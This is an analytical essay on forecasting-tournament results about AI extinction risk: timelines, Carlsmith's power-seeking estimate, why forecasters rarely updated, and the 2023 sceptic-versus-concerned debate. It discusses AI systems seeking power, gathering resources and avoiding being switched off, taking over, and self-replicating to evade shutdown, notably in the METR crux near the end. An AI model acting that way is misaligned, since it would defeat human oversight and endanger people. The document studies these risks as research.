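In the teams' written rationales, most of the disagreement about extinction from AI was over whether advanced AI would arrive by 2100, whether it would have some means of killing nearly everyone, whether its goals would conflict with ours, and whether people would hand it power.

Forecasters who expected AGI sooner, who were often also more pessimistic about humanity's survival, pointed to rapid recent gains in language, vision and robotics. One team looked at how much data processing had grown over the previous 78 years and argued that even a fraction of that growth would put computers far ahead of today's within a couple of decades. Others replied that this put too much weight on recent progress. They doubted that scaling laws, the observed regularities by which AI models improve as developers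 add computing power and data, would hold all the way to AGI. They thought developers might run out of training data or find the last stretch the hardest, and that AGI might require a new breakthrough whose timing nobody could predict. Hadshar also records a dispute over whether AI could generalise from one kind of task to another. Some forecasters cited Gato, a single DeepMind model that handled many different tasks, as a sign that it could.

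Some considerations could support either short or long timelines. War, for example, might set off an AI arms race or wreck the industry that builds AI. One argument for long timelines, which is hard to evaluate, was that we may live in a simulation that makes AGI impossible.

Much of the timeline debate was about whom to believe. Teams with long timelines noted that the futurist Ray Kurzweil and others had made bold predictions that failed. They thought that Metaculus leaned towards early dates for AI, and one team warned against putting much weight on Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI danger, because it considered him overconfident and his record bad. A team on the other side wrote that most experts expected AGI within one to three decades and that AI in particular domains often outpaced expert predictions. This kind of argument is difficult to settle by discussing AI, because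 a forecaster who thinks that the field always exaggerates will see an expert's confidence as further exaggeration.

These arguments about AGI's arrival also appeared in the rationales for the extinction and catastrophe questions. One team reasoned that the risk is lower because a catastrophe on this scale probably requires AGI, and many experts doubt that current methods can produce it. For these forecasters, at least, long timelines directly lowered the risk estimate.

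Teams that gave higher probabilities suggested that an AI might design and release a pathogen, deliberately or by accident, or build self-replicating nanobots. One team thought that armed forces would adopt AI for strategic planning without understanding it, making nuclear war more likely over time.

The sceptics responded to each of these points. They argued that making a new pathogen takes a lot of laboratory work, which an AI could not avoid through intelligence alone because it would have to learn from experiments. It would also have to do the work without help from the people it meant to kill. In their view, AI might make countermeasures against bioweapons easier, and it might not change nuclear deterrence. They also argued that an AI that wanted to replace humans would need control of mining, chip supply chains and robot factories, and that the armed forces of the nuclear powers would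 have strong reason to attack it while it was acquiring them.

I think the underlying disagreement is about how far intelligence can substitute for physical resources and time, and it has little to do with when AGI arrives. If anything, a later arrival could make AI more dangerous, because an AI that appears in 2080 may already have automated laboratories and factories to use.

The worried teams thought companies and governments would spend too little on preventing misalignment, meaning an AI whose goals conflict with those of the people who built it. They expected this partly because each would want others to pay and partly because the risk sounds strange. They also feared that developers might get only a few attempts at making a powerful AI safe, especially if its abilities grew from modest to overwhelming very quickly.

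The briefing materials included a step-by-step estimate of the danger by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He gave a 65% chance that highly capable planning systems will become feasible and affordable, and an 80% chance that people will have strong incentives to build and deploy them. He gave a 40% chance that safe versions will be much harder to build than versions that look attractive but seek power in unintended ways, and a 65% chance that some of these systems will seek power with very damaging results. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so the chance of all four is their product, about 13.5%. This figure does not account for whether such systems would permanently defeat humanity.

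Only the first of Carlsmith's steps is about whether the technology arrives. If a forecaster became certain of that step, the product of the probabilities would rise from 13.5% to 20.8%. Someone who doubted the later steps would still have a low estimate after accepting that the technology will arrive. The risk of misalignment depends partly on the date, since a later arrival leaves more years for safety research, but forecasters who agree on a date could still disagree about how hard alignment is.

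The teams also disagreed about whether people would give AI the power to do harm. Some expected regulation to work, and expected governments and companies to keep AI away from critical systems because the danger would be obvious. Others thought people would give AI control of those systems anyway because it would run them so much more efficiently. This disagreement, too, has very little to do with when AGI arrives, though how abruptly AI improves does matter, because regulators need time to react.

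McCluskey, the worried superforecaster, wished the organisers had concentrated on two questions other than when AGI will arrive: when unaligned AGI would become dangerous, and how suddenly AGI would pass from human to superhuman ability.

### Why so few people changed their minds

Some participants blamed the discussion itself. One reported that only about a third of their group took part, that the quality was barely above that of ordinary internet argument, and that a teammate believed humanity could not go extinct unless God decided to end the world. The participant who reported this also believed that FRI had wrongly counted them as a superforecaster. Another suspected that the selection of superforecasters had not been strict. A different participant replied that the best discussions came in the later stages.

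Another participant said that by the time superforecasters met experts, everyone had been taking part for months, and FRI had dropped the first team stage's requirement to post on the forum. Someone else doubted that comment threads suited such complicated subjects and had wanted to set up calls. McCluskey found that the persuasion stages dragged on for nearly three months, although discussion had reached sharply diminishing returns after a couple of weeks. FRI asked each person to focus on at least 15 of the 59 questions, which left little time for any one disagreement.

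These accounts come from a handful of the 169 participants, and people with complaints are probably more likely to write about the experience. But the accounts agree enough that the discussion between the two camps was probably thinner than FRI had hoped. If thin discussion were the main cause of the stalemate, the most active participants should have moved noticeably more than the rest, but FRI found that few of them changed their minds either. The participant who raised the problem of fatigue also thought that other causes were stronger. A narrower subject didn't help much. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that in FRI's 2023 debate about AI alone, the two sides closed only about one point of a gap of roughly 20 percentage points.

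Incentives may also explain some of the inertia. The XPT did not pay participants for the accuracy of their own forecasts for 2100, so people who had begun to doubt their numbers lost no money by leaving them alone. But they would have lost no money by changing them either, and people who spend months on a project like this presumably care about being right. A good test would compare how far the same people moved on questions with and without payment for accuracy. The XPT allows only a rough version. FRI has forecasts of AI extinction by 2030 from every stage, and it used reciprocal scoring only for later dates, but payment for accuracy gives people almost no reason to revise a probability near one in a million. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that participants agreed more about near-term AI outcomes than about AI risk, but near-term outcomes are also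 easier to predict.

A third possibility is that people listened mainly to their own side. Superforecasters spent the first team stage only with other superforecasters, and the spread of their forecasts fell on both timeline questions, as one would expect if they deferred to each other. One participant suspected that strong team identities had encouraged stubbornness. Another recalled that some people deferred to group averages or the existing literature, and that perhaps an eighth of the group had copied Carlsmith's model and put in their own numbers. A participant who gave AI extinction a 22% chance thought others had treated Carlsmith and Ord, whose estimate was 10%, as the extreme pessimists and had not wanted to look crazier than them.

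Deference is a better explanation for the superforecasters than for the experts. Only 32 of the 80 experts who started were AI specialists, and they were on teams with people from other fields, so they had no group of fellow specialists to defer to. Even among superforecasters, a narrowing spread does not prove deference, because forecasts also converge when people read the same good argument or correct careless answers that a teammate points out.

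Karger and colleagues offered a more psychological explanation in 2025. They wrote that the stalemate would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesian agents, who revise their probabilities in line with each new piece of evidence. It is less puzzling if participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and did so more freely on questions where no outcome would soon prove them wrong.

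A Bayesian multiplies the odds of a claim by the strength of the new evidence, which is how many times likelier that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The median superforecaster's 0.38% amounts to odds of about 1 to 262, and the median expert's 3% to about 1 to 32. To move from the first estimate to the second, a superforecaster would need evidence about eight times likelier if AI is going to cause extinction than if it isn't. A forum comment will rarely be that strong, and an argument the reader has already taken into account should have no effect, so a perfectly rational participant could hardly change their forecast over the four months.

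Each group's opinion was itself evidence for the other. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two Bayesians with the same prior beliefs must agree once their current probabilities are common knowledge. If a typical superforecaster and a typical expert had each averaged the two forecasts with equal weight, using log odds, both would have ended at about 1.1%. Instead, the groups finished eightfold apart, even though participants could read one another's forecasts for weeks.

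Aumann's result does not apply if people start from different priors, and it gives them no reason to trust someone whose judgement they think is bad. Each camp had reasons to distrust the other's judgement. McCluskey found that many superforecasters saw recent progress as the kind of hype that had led to disappointment before, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who found it a great mystery how an AI could understand causality. He pointed this person to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical treatment of cause and effect, and the person came to think the problem might be solvable. But McCluskey suspected that the person had other sticking points that they never got to discuss.

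Readers of FRI's results disagreed about which group should have deferred to the other. One argued that forecasting AI extinction is partly forecasting geopolitics, because humanity would have to lose a struggle, and that people who build software have no special knowledge of weapons or war. Another replied that almost everyone grows up with a rough understanding of geopolitics but not of AI, and that there are far fewer comparable historical cases for AI, so outsiders to AI are at a greater disadvantage. Both points seem right to me, but they apply to different steps of the argument. The experts' knowledge helps most in judging whether and when AGI will arrive, and less in judging whether it could defeat several armies.

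As evidence of confirmation-seeking, Karger and colleagues note that the strongest proponents of AI risk, who also overestimated other people's worry, gave extreme forecasts on long-range questions but not on short-range ones. The overestimation fits their account, since a person who keeps collecting support for one view may well come to think it is more widely held than it is. But a sincere Bayesian who expected AI to be ordinary for some years and then suddenly dangerous would produce the same pattern of forecasts.

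This evidence also concerns only the experts. The superforecasters did not move towards the experts either, and they were better than the experts at predicting what other superforecasters thought, so a mistaken view of general opinion is less likely to explain why they did not move. They may have been just as selective in what they read, treating each failed prediction by an AI enthusiast as further proof of hype. One participant suspected that both groups were biased, with experts inclined to overrate the risk and superforecasters to underrate it. To test for such bias, researchers would need to know which arguments each person read and how much those arguments moved people who had no earlier opinion about AI.

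## The follow-up survey: how much of the risk gap is about timing

A forecaster can put the risk of extinction from AI well under 1% because she thinks advanced AI is many decades away, or because she thinks humanity would survive its arrival. To tell these reasons apart, we need her estimate of the conditional risk, the chance of extinction if AGI arrives. FRI asked for this estimate only in a follow-up questionnaire, the postmortem survey.

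### What FRI asked once the tournament was over

Between November 2022 and February 2023, FRI received survey responses from 78 superforecasters and 59 experts (23 of them AI specialists). These were 88% of the superforecasters and 74% of the experts who had entered the tournament. About half of the experts had dropped out of the tournament, so some of the dropouts must have answered the survey.

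Everyone answered the survey alone, and FRI did not pay for accuracy, though it had not paid for the accuracy of people's own 2100 forecasts in the tournament either. The lack of discussion may matter more, because teammates in the tournament could point out when two of someone's answers contradicted each other.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, while people were still answering the survey. Hadshar notes the date but does not separate earlier answers from later ones, so the published medians don't show what effect the release had. The survey's timelines are longer than the tournament's, although one would expect ChatGPT to shorten them.

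The two main timing questions were about whether AGI and transformative AI (TAI) would arrive by 2070. FRI defined AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms the world as profoundly as such systems would. It defined TAI as a year of world growth above 15%, the same event as in the tournament's growth question. That definition doesn't mention AI, so a boom caused by cheap fusion power would count. FRI also repeated the growth question with 2100 as the deadline.

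| Median forecast | Superforecasters | All experts | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 25% | 20% |
| TAI by 2070 | 3.8% | 16% | 15% |
| World growth above 15% in some year by 2100 | 3% | 10% | 5% |
| *Number answering* | *78* | *58–59* | *23* |

The timeline gap looks small for AGI, where the domain experts' probability is about one and a half times the superforecasters', and large for TAI, where it is four times. The AI specialists gave slightly lower probabilities than the whole pool of experts on both 2070 questions, so the experts' shorter timelines do not come only from people who work on AI.

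### The risk if AGI arrives by 2070

FRI asked people to assume that AGI had arisen by 2070 and to give the probability of human extinction by 2100 and by 2200. It then asked the same about TAI. Hadshar compares the answers with the same people's tournament forecasts of AI extinction, so the figures in the top row differ from the 0.38% and 3% for the full groups.

| Median probability of extinction | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
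|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 | 1.8 |
| By 2100, if AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 | 5 |
| By 2100, if TAI by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 | 2 |
| By 2200, if AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 | 4 |
| By 2200, if TAI by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 | 2 |

Assuming that AGI arrives by 2070 more than quadruples the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk by 2100 and triples the experts' estimate. The superforecasters' estimate rises by a larger factor because they thought AGI less likely, and the ratio between the two groups' estimates falls from about nine to six. This is what one would expect if timelines explained part of the gap, but the experts' estimate is still about six times as high when both groups assume AGI by the same date. The gap in percentage points widens, because the assumption raises both estimates and the experts' was higher to begin with.

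For TAI, the ratio falls to three, but only because the experts gave a lower risk for TAI than for AGI, while the superforecasters gave 1% for both. The experts may have done so because TAI requires a year of rapid measured GDP growth, which suggests a working economy and people alive to benefit from it. An AI that killed everyone soon after its arrival would never produce such a year. The AGI definition has no such requirement.

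The answers for 2200 suggest that the two groups disagree about how soon after AGI the harm would come, as well as about when AGI will come. Given that AGI has arrived, the superforecasters put the risk at 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, while the experts put it at 6% and 7%. A small, constant danger in every year after AGI would produce roughly the superforecasters' pattern. If AGI came in 2060, for example, a risk of 0.025% a year would add up to about 1% by 2100 and 3.4% by 2200. The experts' answers fit a danger concentrated in the first decades, after which humanity is either gone or mostly safe. So a good part of the sixfold gap for 2100 is about how quickly the harm would follow AGI.

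The survey's wording is a problem, though, because it asked about "human extinction" without naming a cause, whereas the tournament's AI question asked about extinction caused by AI. Someone who read the survey question literally would have included nuclear war and pandemics. In the tournament, superforecasters had put extinction from all causes by 2100 at 1%, the same figure they gave in the survey assuming AGI. Experts from all fields had said 6%, which is also what the domain experts gave in the survey. If respondents read the question literally, learning that AGI will arrive by 2070 might not have changed anyone's mind about extinction.

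That reading is hard to believe, since a question that opens with AGI prompts people to think about AI. It is also unclear how much other causes could have added. Superforecasters' medians for extinction from nuclear weapons, pathogens and other natural events by 2100 sum to about 0.09%. (The figures for pathogens come from the survey too, because FRI's funders had worried that discussing engineered pathogens in the tournament could spread dangerous information.) But subtracting their 0.38% for AI from their 1% for all causes leaves 0.62% for other causes. The part of the superforecasters' 1% due to AI could therefore be anywhere from about 0.4% to 0.9%.

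### Splitting the gap into timing and danger

The survey makes it possible to estimate how much of the gap would close if the groups agreed on when AGI will arrive. The arithmetic here is not FRI's, though it uses FRI's medians. It starts from a rule that any consistent forecaster must obey:

risk by 2100 = P(AGI by 2070) × risk if AGI by 2070 + P(no AGI by 2070) × risk if not

FRI asked for every quantity in this equation except the last, the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 if AGI has not arrived by 2070, but we can solve for it. For the superforecasters, 0.225% = 0.13 × 1% + 0.87 × *x*, so *x* is about 0.11%. For the domain experts, 2% = 0.20 × 6% + 0.80 × *y*, so *y* is 1%. Some risk remains in that case because AGI could still arrive in the 2070s or 2080s, and AI that falls short of AGI could do terrible damage.

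If the superforecasters adopted the experts' 20% probability of AGI by 2070 and changed nothing else, their risk estimate would be 0.20 × 1% + 0.80 × 0.11%, or about 0.29%. If the experts instead adopted the superforecasters' 13%, their risk estimate would be 0.13 × 6% + 0.87 × 1%, or 1.65%. The table includes two more extreme cases.

| Change | Risk by 2100 | Share of the 1.8-point gap that closes |
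|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters adopt the experts' 20% | 0.29% | 3.5% |
| Superforecasters become certain of AGI by 2070 | 1% | 44% |
| Experts adopt the superforecasters' 13% | 1.65% | 20% |
| Experts become certain of no AGI by 2070 | 1% | 56% |

On these figures, a superforecaster who became certain that AGI would arrive by 2070 would still put the risk at only half the experts' estimate, which the experts gave while thinking AGI unlikely by then. Experts who ruled out AGI by 2070 would still put the risk at more than four times the superforecasters' present estimate.

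How much of the risk gap timing explains depends on whose timeline changes, because the probability of AGI matters more to a group that thinks AGI adds more risk. Moving that probability by seven points, from 13% to 20% or back, changes a group's estimate of extinction risk by 0.07 times the difference between its estimates with and without AGI. That difference is 0.9 points for superforecasters and 5 points for experts. Someone who thinks AGI is fairly safe would therefore barely change their extinction forecast on news about when it will arrive.

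If the superforecasters kept their own timeline but adopted the experts' two conditional risks, their estimate would reach 1.65%, closing 80% of the gap. Adopting only the experts' timeline would close 3.5%. The remaining 16% or so closes only if they adopt both, so whether to count it as "timing" or "danger" is a matter of convention. Timing's share of the gap is 3.5% if this part is counted as danger, 20% if it is counted as timing, and about 12% if it is split evenly.

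The choice matters less if one measures the gap as a ratio. The superforecasters' risk estimate rises from 0.225% to 0.29%, a factor of 1.28, and the experts' falls from 2% to 1.65%, a factor of 1.21. On a logarithmic scale, these changes close 11% and 9% of the gap.

The same calculation for TAI instead of AGI attributes 5% of the risk gap to timing if the superforecasters adopt the experts' timeline, and 7% if the experts adopt the superforecasters'. The groups disagree far more about when TAI will arrive than about when AGI will, but both think TAI adds less danger than AGI does. The experts' figures imply that more than three quarters of the risk they forecast comes from scenarios without a year of explosive growth by 2070, so for them the growth threshold is a poor marker of when the danger begins.

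The calculation treats all arrivals before 2070 alike, which could hide some of the effect of timing. If, for example, the experts pictured AGI in 2045 and the superforecasters pictured it in 2065, the experts allowed 55 years for it to cause extinction before 2100 and the superforecasters only 35. With equal danger in each year after arrival, that difference would explain a ratio of 1.6 between their conditional risks. On the same assumption, the ratio could reach at most about 2.6, if the experts pictured AGI in 2023 and the superforecasters in 2070, but the actual ratio is six. Arrival dates would explain more if the danger began only some decades after AGI, but the experts' own answers for 2200 suggest that they expected the danger early.

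### What medians can and cannot support

The rule in the equation applies to each person's forecasts but not to group medians, because the person with the median answer to one question is usually not the person with the median answer to another. An invented example with three forecasters shows how far off the rule can be for medians. All three think AI cannot cause extinction without AGI.

| | P(AGI by 2070) | Risk if AGI | Risk if not | Overall risk |
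|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 10% | 1% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Emil | 20% | 10% | 0% | 2% |
| Farah | 80% | 0.5% | 0% | 0.4% |
| *Median* | *20%* | *1%* | *0%* | *0.4%* |

Each row is consistent, but the medians are not, since 20% of 1% is only 0.2%. Solving for "risk if not" from the other three medians gives 0.25%, although all three people said zero. The 0.11% and 1% in the real calculation could contain the same kind of error, and its size depends on how timelines and conditional risk are related within each group.

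The inputs are also coarse, since a median of exactly 1% probably means that many people typed a round number. If the superforecasters' true median for the risk given AGI were 0.5%, the share of the gap that closes when they adopt the experts' timeline would fall from 3.5% to about 1%. If it were 1.5%, the share would rise to about 6%. Excluding the non-AI causes that some of them may have counted would put the share between about 1% and 3%. For the experts, a conditional risk of 5% or 7% instead of 6% would put the share between 15% and 25%.

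People also gave their overall risk in October and their conditional risk up to four months later, after some of them had presumably tried ChatGPT. If some experts had become more worried in between, the jump from 2% to 6% would include that change as well as the effect of assuming AGI. One of the two expert medians comes from 21 people and the other from 23.

### Contradictions among the timeline answers

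A larger worry is that the participants' timelines depended heavily on how FRI asked for them. The clearest contradiction is in the growth forecasts. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the probability for 2100 should be at least as high. Yet superforecasters gave 3.75% for TAI by 2070 and 3% for the same growth by 2100. All experts gave 16% and 10%, and domain experts gave 15% and 5%.

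Unlike in the example above, the use of medians can't explain this discrepancy. If every person's answer for 2100 were at least as high as their answer for 2070, the group's median for 2100 would also be at least as high. So at least one person in each group must have given inconsistent answers, with a lower one for 2100 than for 2070. The superforecasters' small discrepancy might come from very few people, but the domain experts' threefold discrepancy is harder to attribute to one or two mistakes.

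The most likely explanation is that people did not notice they were answering the same question twice. "Transformative AI by 2070" brings to mind machines taking over research and production, while "growth above 15%" brings to mind two centuries of growth that never came near that rate. People often judge a specific, vivid story more likely than a plainly described event that includes it.

FRI found another inconsistency when it asked people how much they agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, by the end of 2072. About 38% of superforecasters agreed or strongly agreed, but only 26% had given AGI by 2070 a probability of at least 50%. Among experts, 61% agreed or strongly agreed, but only 36% had given a probability of at least 50%. The two extra years can't explain differences that large. Some people may have agreed because they thought AGI was quite possible rather than likely, or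 may have had a looser definition of AGI in mind than FRI's.

The survey answers also seem inconsistent with the tournament forecasts. In the tournament, superforecasters gave a 50% chance of advanced AI by 2060 and a 21% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, but in the survey they gave AGI by 2070 only 13%. Different standards explain at least part of this, since a system could pass the tournament's four tests without being a cheap substitute for plumbers and nurses. Still, a superforecaster who thinks Bostrom will probably have declared AGI by 2100, but gives AI only a 13% chance of fully replacing labour by 2070, must expect either a very long delay between the two or that Bostrom will apply a fairly loose standard.

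### Putting the superforecasters' numbers into Cotra's model

The widest discrepancy comes from putting the participants' forecasts about computing into Ajeya Cotra's model of when transformative AI becomes affordable. In her 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 methods. She based the estimate on "biological anchors", such as the computation a human brain performs while growing up, or the computation evolution performed in producing brains. These anchors differ by many orders of magnitude, so her estimate is a wide probability distribution.

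Next she projected how much computation a developer could afford in each future year, given the price of computing, spending on training runs and progress in algorithms. The probability of TAI in a given year is the share of the first distribution that falls at or below that amount.

The tournament included questions close to these last three inputs, and Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, compared the superforecasters' medians with Cotra's figures:

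| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ (2025) | 7 × 10¹⁷ (2024) |
| Years for the price of computing to halve | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Years for that spending to double | 2.5 | 8.4 |
| Years for algorithms to halve the computation needed | 2–3.5 | 1.6 |

Under the superforecasters' starting assumptions, the largest training run could use about 155 times less computation than under Cotra's. The gap then widens, because over ten years cheaper computing and larger budgets multiply the computation a developer can buy by 256 at Cotra's rates but by only about 12 at the superforecasters'. The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress, which makes up part of the difference, but their forecasts were for image classification, a narrow task where gains come more easily.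 The slow spending growth they forecast delays TAI more than any other input.

With these inputs, Cotra's model gives about a 35% chance of TAI by 2070, more than nine times the 3.75% that superforecasters gave when FRI asked them directly. Hadshar did not claim that the superforecasters really believed 35%, and their comments during the tournament suggested that most would not accept Cotra's assumptions. The model is extremely sensitive to Cotra's estimate of how much computation TAI requires, and with a low enough estimate, the superforecasters' inputs would be compatible with very short timelines.

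The two figures also describe different things. Cotra's model covers only whether a developer can afford the training run, whereas the survey question required world output to jump within a year. Factory capacity, regulation and reluctant customers could all delay or prevent that jump after the training run. A superforecaster could consistently think the training run 35% likely and the jump 3.75% likely, but only if they believed the jump would follow within the period about one time in ten.

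With the superforecasters' inputs, the model reaches 50% in about 2080 according to Hadshar's post on timelines, but in about 2090 according to Hadshar's post on the model. The later date fits the model's other outputs of 35% by 2070 and about 60% by 2100, since a straight line between those points crosses 50% in 2088. Reaching 50% by 2080 would mean gaining 15 points in the 2070s and then only 10 in the following twenty years. Cotra's own median was 2050 when she published the report, and she moved it to 2040 in 2022.

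The model's median runs from about 2065 with the optimistic ends of the superforecasters' ranges to after 2100 with the pessimistic ends. Switching to the Direct Approach model, published in 2023 by Epoch, an organisation that studies trends in AI, moves the median about as far. That model uses scaling laws to estimate how much training a system needs to match human performance on a transformative task. According to *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, it gives a median of 2065 with the superforecasters' numbers and 2052 with the experts'.

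Together, these are the chances that the superforecasters' various answers imply for 2070, with those of all the experts for comparison:

| Route to a probability for 2070 | Superforecasters | All experts |
|---|---|---|
| TAI, asked directly | 3.75% | 16% |
| AGI, asked directly | 13% | 25% |
| Their inputs in Cotra's model | 35% | similar |
| Bostrom affirms AGI (straight line from 2050 to 2100) | 43% | 62% |
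| Their inputs in the Direct Approach model | 53% | 65% |
| Advanced AI | over 50% | over 50% |

The experts' estimates are higher than the superforecasters' almost everywhere, but estimates differ much more between routes than between the two groups. Whether superforecasters appear to expect transformative AI within their grandchildren's lifetimes or not at all depends mainly on the question. The inputs may also have been too cautious. In 2023 Hadshar noted that Epoch's estimate of the most expensive training run to date already exceeded the superforecasters' forecast of $35 million for 2024, and the Forecasting Research Institute later found that participants, especially superforecasters, had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks.

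The superforecasters' risk forecasts are at least compatible with their long timelines. If they put extinction at 0.225% overall and at 1% given AGI by 2070, they cannot consistently put AGI by 2070 above 22.5%, because the risk from scenarios with AGI by 2070 would then exceed their total. The 35% and 53% are therefore inconsistent with the conditional risks they gave, unless the AI in those models is much less dangerous than the AGI in the survey.

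The split between timing and danger is fragile when calculated from the experts' side, because their timelines are unstable. If their real probability of AGI by 2070 was 30%, which is still far below what several of the other ways of estimating it give, and their extinction risks of 2% overall and 6% given AGI by 2070 were right, nearly all of their risk would lie in worlds with AGI by 2070. Adopting the superforecasters' 13% probability of AGI would then lower the experts' risk to about 1%, closing 55% of the gap, compared with a fifth under the survey's 20%. Adopting the 30% would raise the superforecasters' risk only to 0.38%, closing less than a tenth of the gap, because they thought AGI would add so little danger.

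## The 2023 debate between sceptical and concerned forecasters

Some readers of the 2022 results attributed the stalemate to shallow discussion of AI, which was only one subject among many. FRI tested this explanation in April and May 2023 with a smaller project on AI alone. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) calls the project an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and say in advance what evidence would change their minds.

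FRI chose 22 people because they disagreed. The eleven "sceptics", nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put AI extinction by 2100 below 1% in the XPT and written good rationales. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well, and FRI expected them to put the risk above 10%. FRI found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Because of this selection, the gap between the groups does not show how common either view is. The median forecast for AI extinction among the XPT's domain experts was 3%, while the concerned group started at 25% on a slightly wider question.

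The project lasted eight weeks, and FRI paid participants by the hour. The median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant worked 31. The sceptics read essays by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, and most attended three question sessions with AI risk specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for questions that might change their minds.

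The main forecast was the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term covers human extinction and "unrecoverable collapse", in which either world output stays below $1 trillion a year (roughly a hundredth of its present level) or the population stays below one million. The collapse must begin before 2100 and last for at least a million years.

### How far the two sides moved

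| Risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank from 24.9 points to 19.9, almost entirely because six members of the concerned group lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error, so the sceptics' forecasts as a group hardly changed.

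The debate explains little of the change. GPT-4 had just appeared, and three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts cited the response to AI by governments or the public. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI research had started to look more feasible. A fourth had thought more about how often other species died out after humans arrived. A fifth had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that falls outside FRI's definition, and the sixth gave no reason.

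The fifth person's change points to a problem with the definition of existential catastrophe, because someone can lower their forecast without becoming less worried. Ryan, a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) summary of the project, estimated that FRI's definition covers only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expects from AI. He thought that AI systems that seized power would probably run a booming economy and keep some humans alive. They might kill hundreds of millions of people while taking power, or they might gain legal rights and peacefully accumulate nearly all resources. Neither outcome counts as extinction or collapse under that definition.

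FRI replied that it had struggled to define a permanent dystopia precisely, and that its advisers from the concerned side had thought extinction and collapse would cover enough. It had also asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years. The concerned median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%, so the groups disagree about more than whether a few people would survive. But this doesn't fully answer Ryan, because that question also leaves out a takeover that kills few people. How far the groups differ on the chance of a takeover is unknown.

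### Whether they understood each other

FRI considered four explanations for the disagreement: the two sides might not have engaged with each other's arguments, might expect different things by 2030, might expect different things in the longer run, or might differ in ways that have little to do with AI.

Rosenberg and colleagues report "moderate evidence" against the idea that the two groups disagreed because of a lack of engagement. At the end of the debate, FRI asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. Each side could state the other's case much as its supporters did, and most of the arguments had already come up in the XPT. The sceptics objected that extinction requires many things to go wrong in a short time and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. The concerned group relied partly on instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would find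 it useful to gather resources and avoid being switched off.

One commenter noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned position left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that *survival* requires many things to go right. This may be the most important item on the list. If extinction requires five things to go wrong, each with a 70% chance given the others, the chance of extinction is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If survival instead requires five things to go right, each with a 70% chance given the others, the chance of extinction is about 83%. The estimate therefore depends largely on which outcome a forecaster thinks needs the long list of conditions, and two people can repeat each other's points accurately without noticing that they have chosen differently.

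Seven of the eleven sceptics said they were satisfied with the concerned group, and six of the eleven concerned participants said the same of the sceptics. Some people on each side still felt misunderstood, but the format was much more intensive than the XPT's comment threads, and the sceptics spent about ten hours a week on it. The superforecasters' median rose by only 0.02 points, which suggests that their disagreement was not just a result of never having heard the arguments properly.

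### Questions that could change minds by 2030

To test whether different expectations for the next few years explain the disagreement, FRI looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers should change people's estimates of the risk. FRI and the participants came up with about 250 ideas. FRI turned the best into 33 questions that took about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour each.

For each question, participants gave the probability that the event would happen and the probability of existential catastrophe if it did. FRI then calculated the risk if the event did not happen. A good crux has to be reasonably likely as well as informative, because even a shocking event is unlikely to change anyone's mind if it almost certainly won't happen.

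The best crux for bringing the sides together concerned METR, then called ARC Evals, which assesses whether leading AI systems could be catastrophically dangerous. FRI asked whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models can copy themselves autonomously, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down outside a controlled setting. This question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, counting its quick and longer versions together.

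FRI illustrates the calculation with the pair in the middle of the ranking, whom it calls Blake (a sceptic) and Yael (concerned):

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that METR finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if METR finds them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The gap would grow if METR found the abilities and shrink if it did not, so the expected gap depends on how likely the finding is. Blake puts the probability at 15% and Yael at 31.5%, and FRI compromises by taking the geometric mean of their odds. Blake's odds are 0.15/0.85 = 0.176 and Yael's are 0.315/0.685 = 0.460. The square root of their product is 0.285, which corresponds to a probability of 22.2%. The expected gap is therefore 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points.

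Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.48 points, which is 5.35% less than 22.7. The small difference arises because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale and then express the percentage in points. Either way, the best crux is predicted to close about one point of the gap once its question resolves. This is separate from the five points by which the medians moved during the project.

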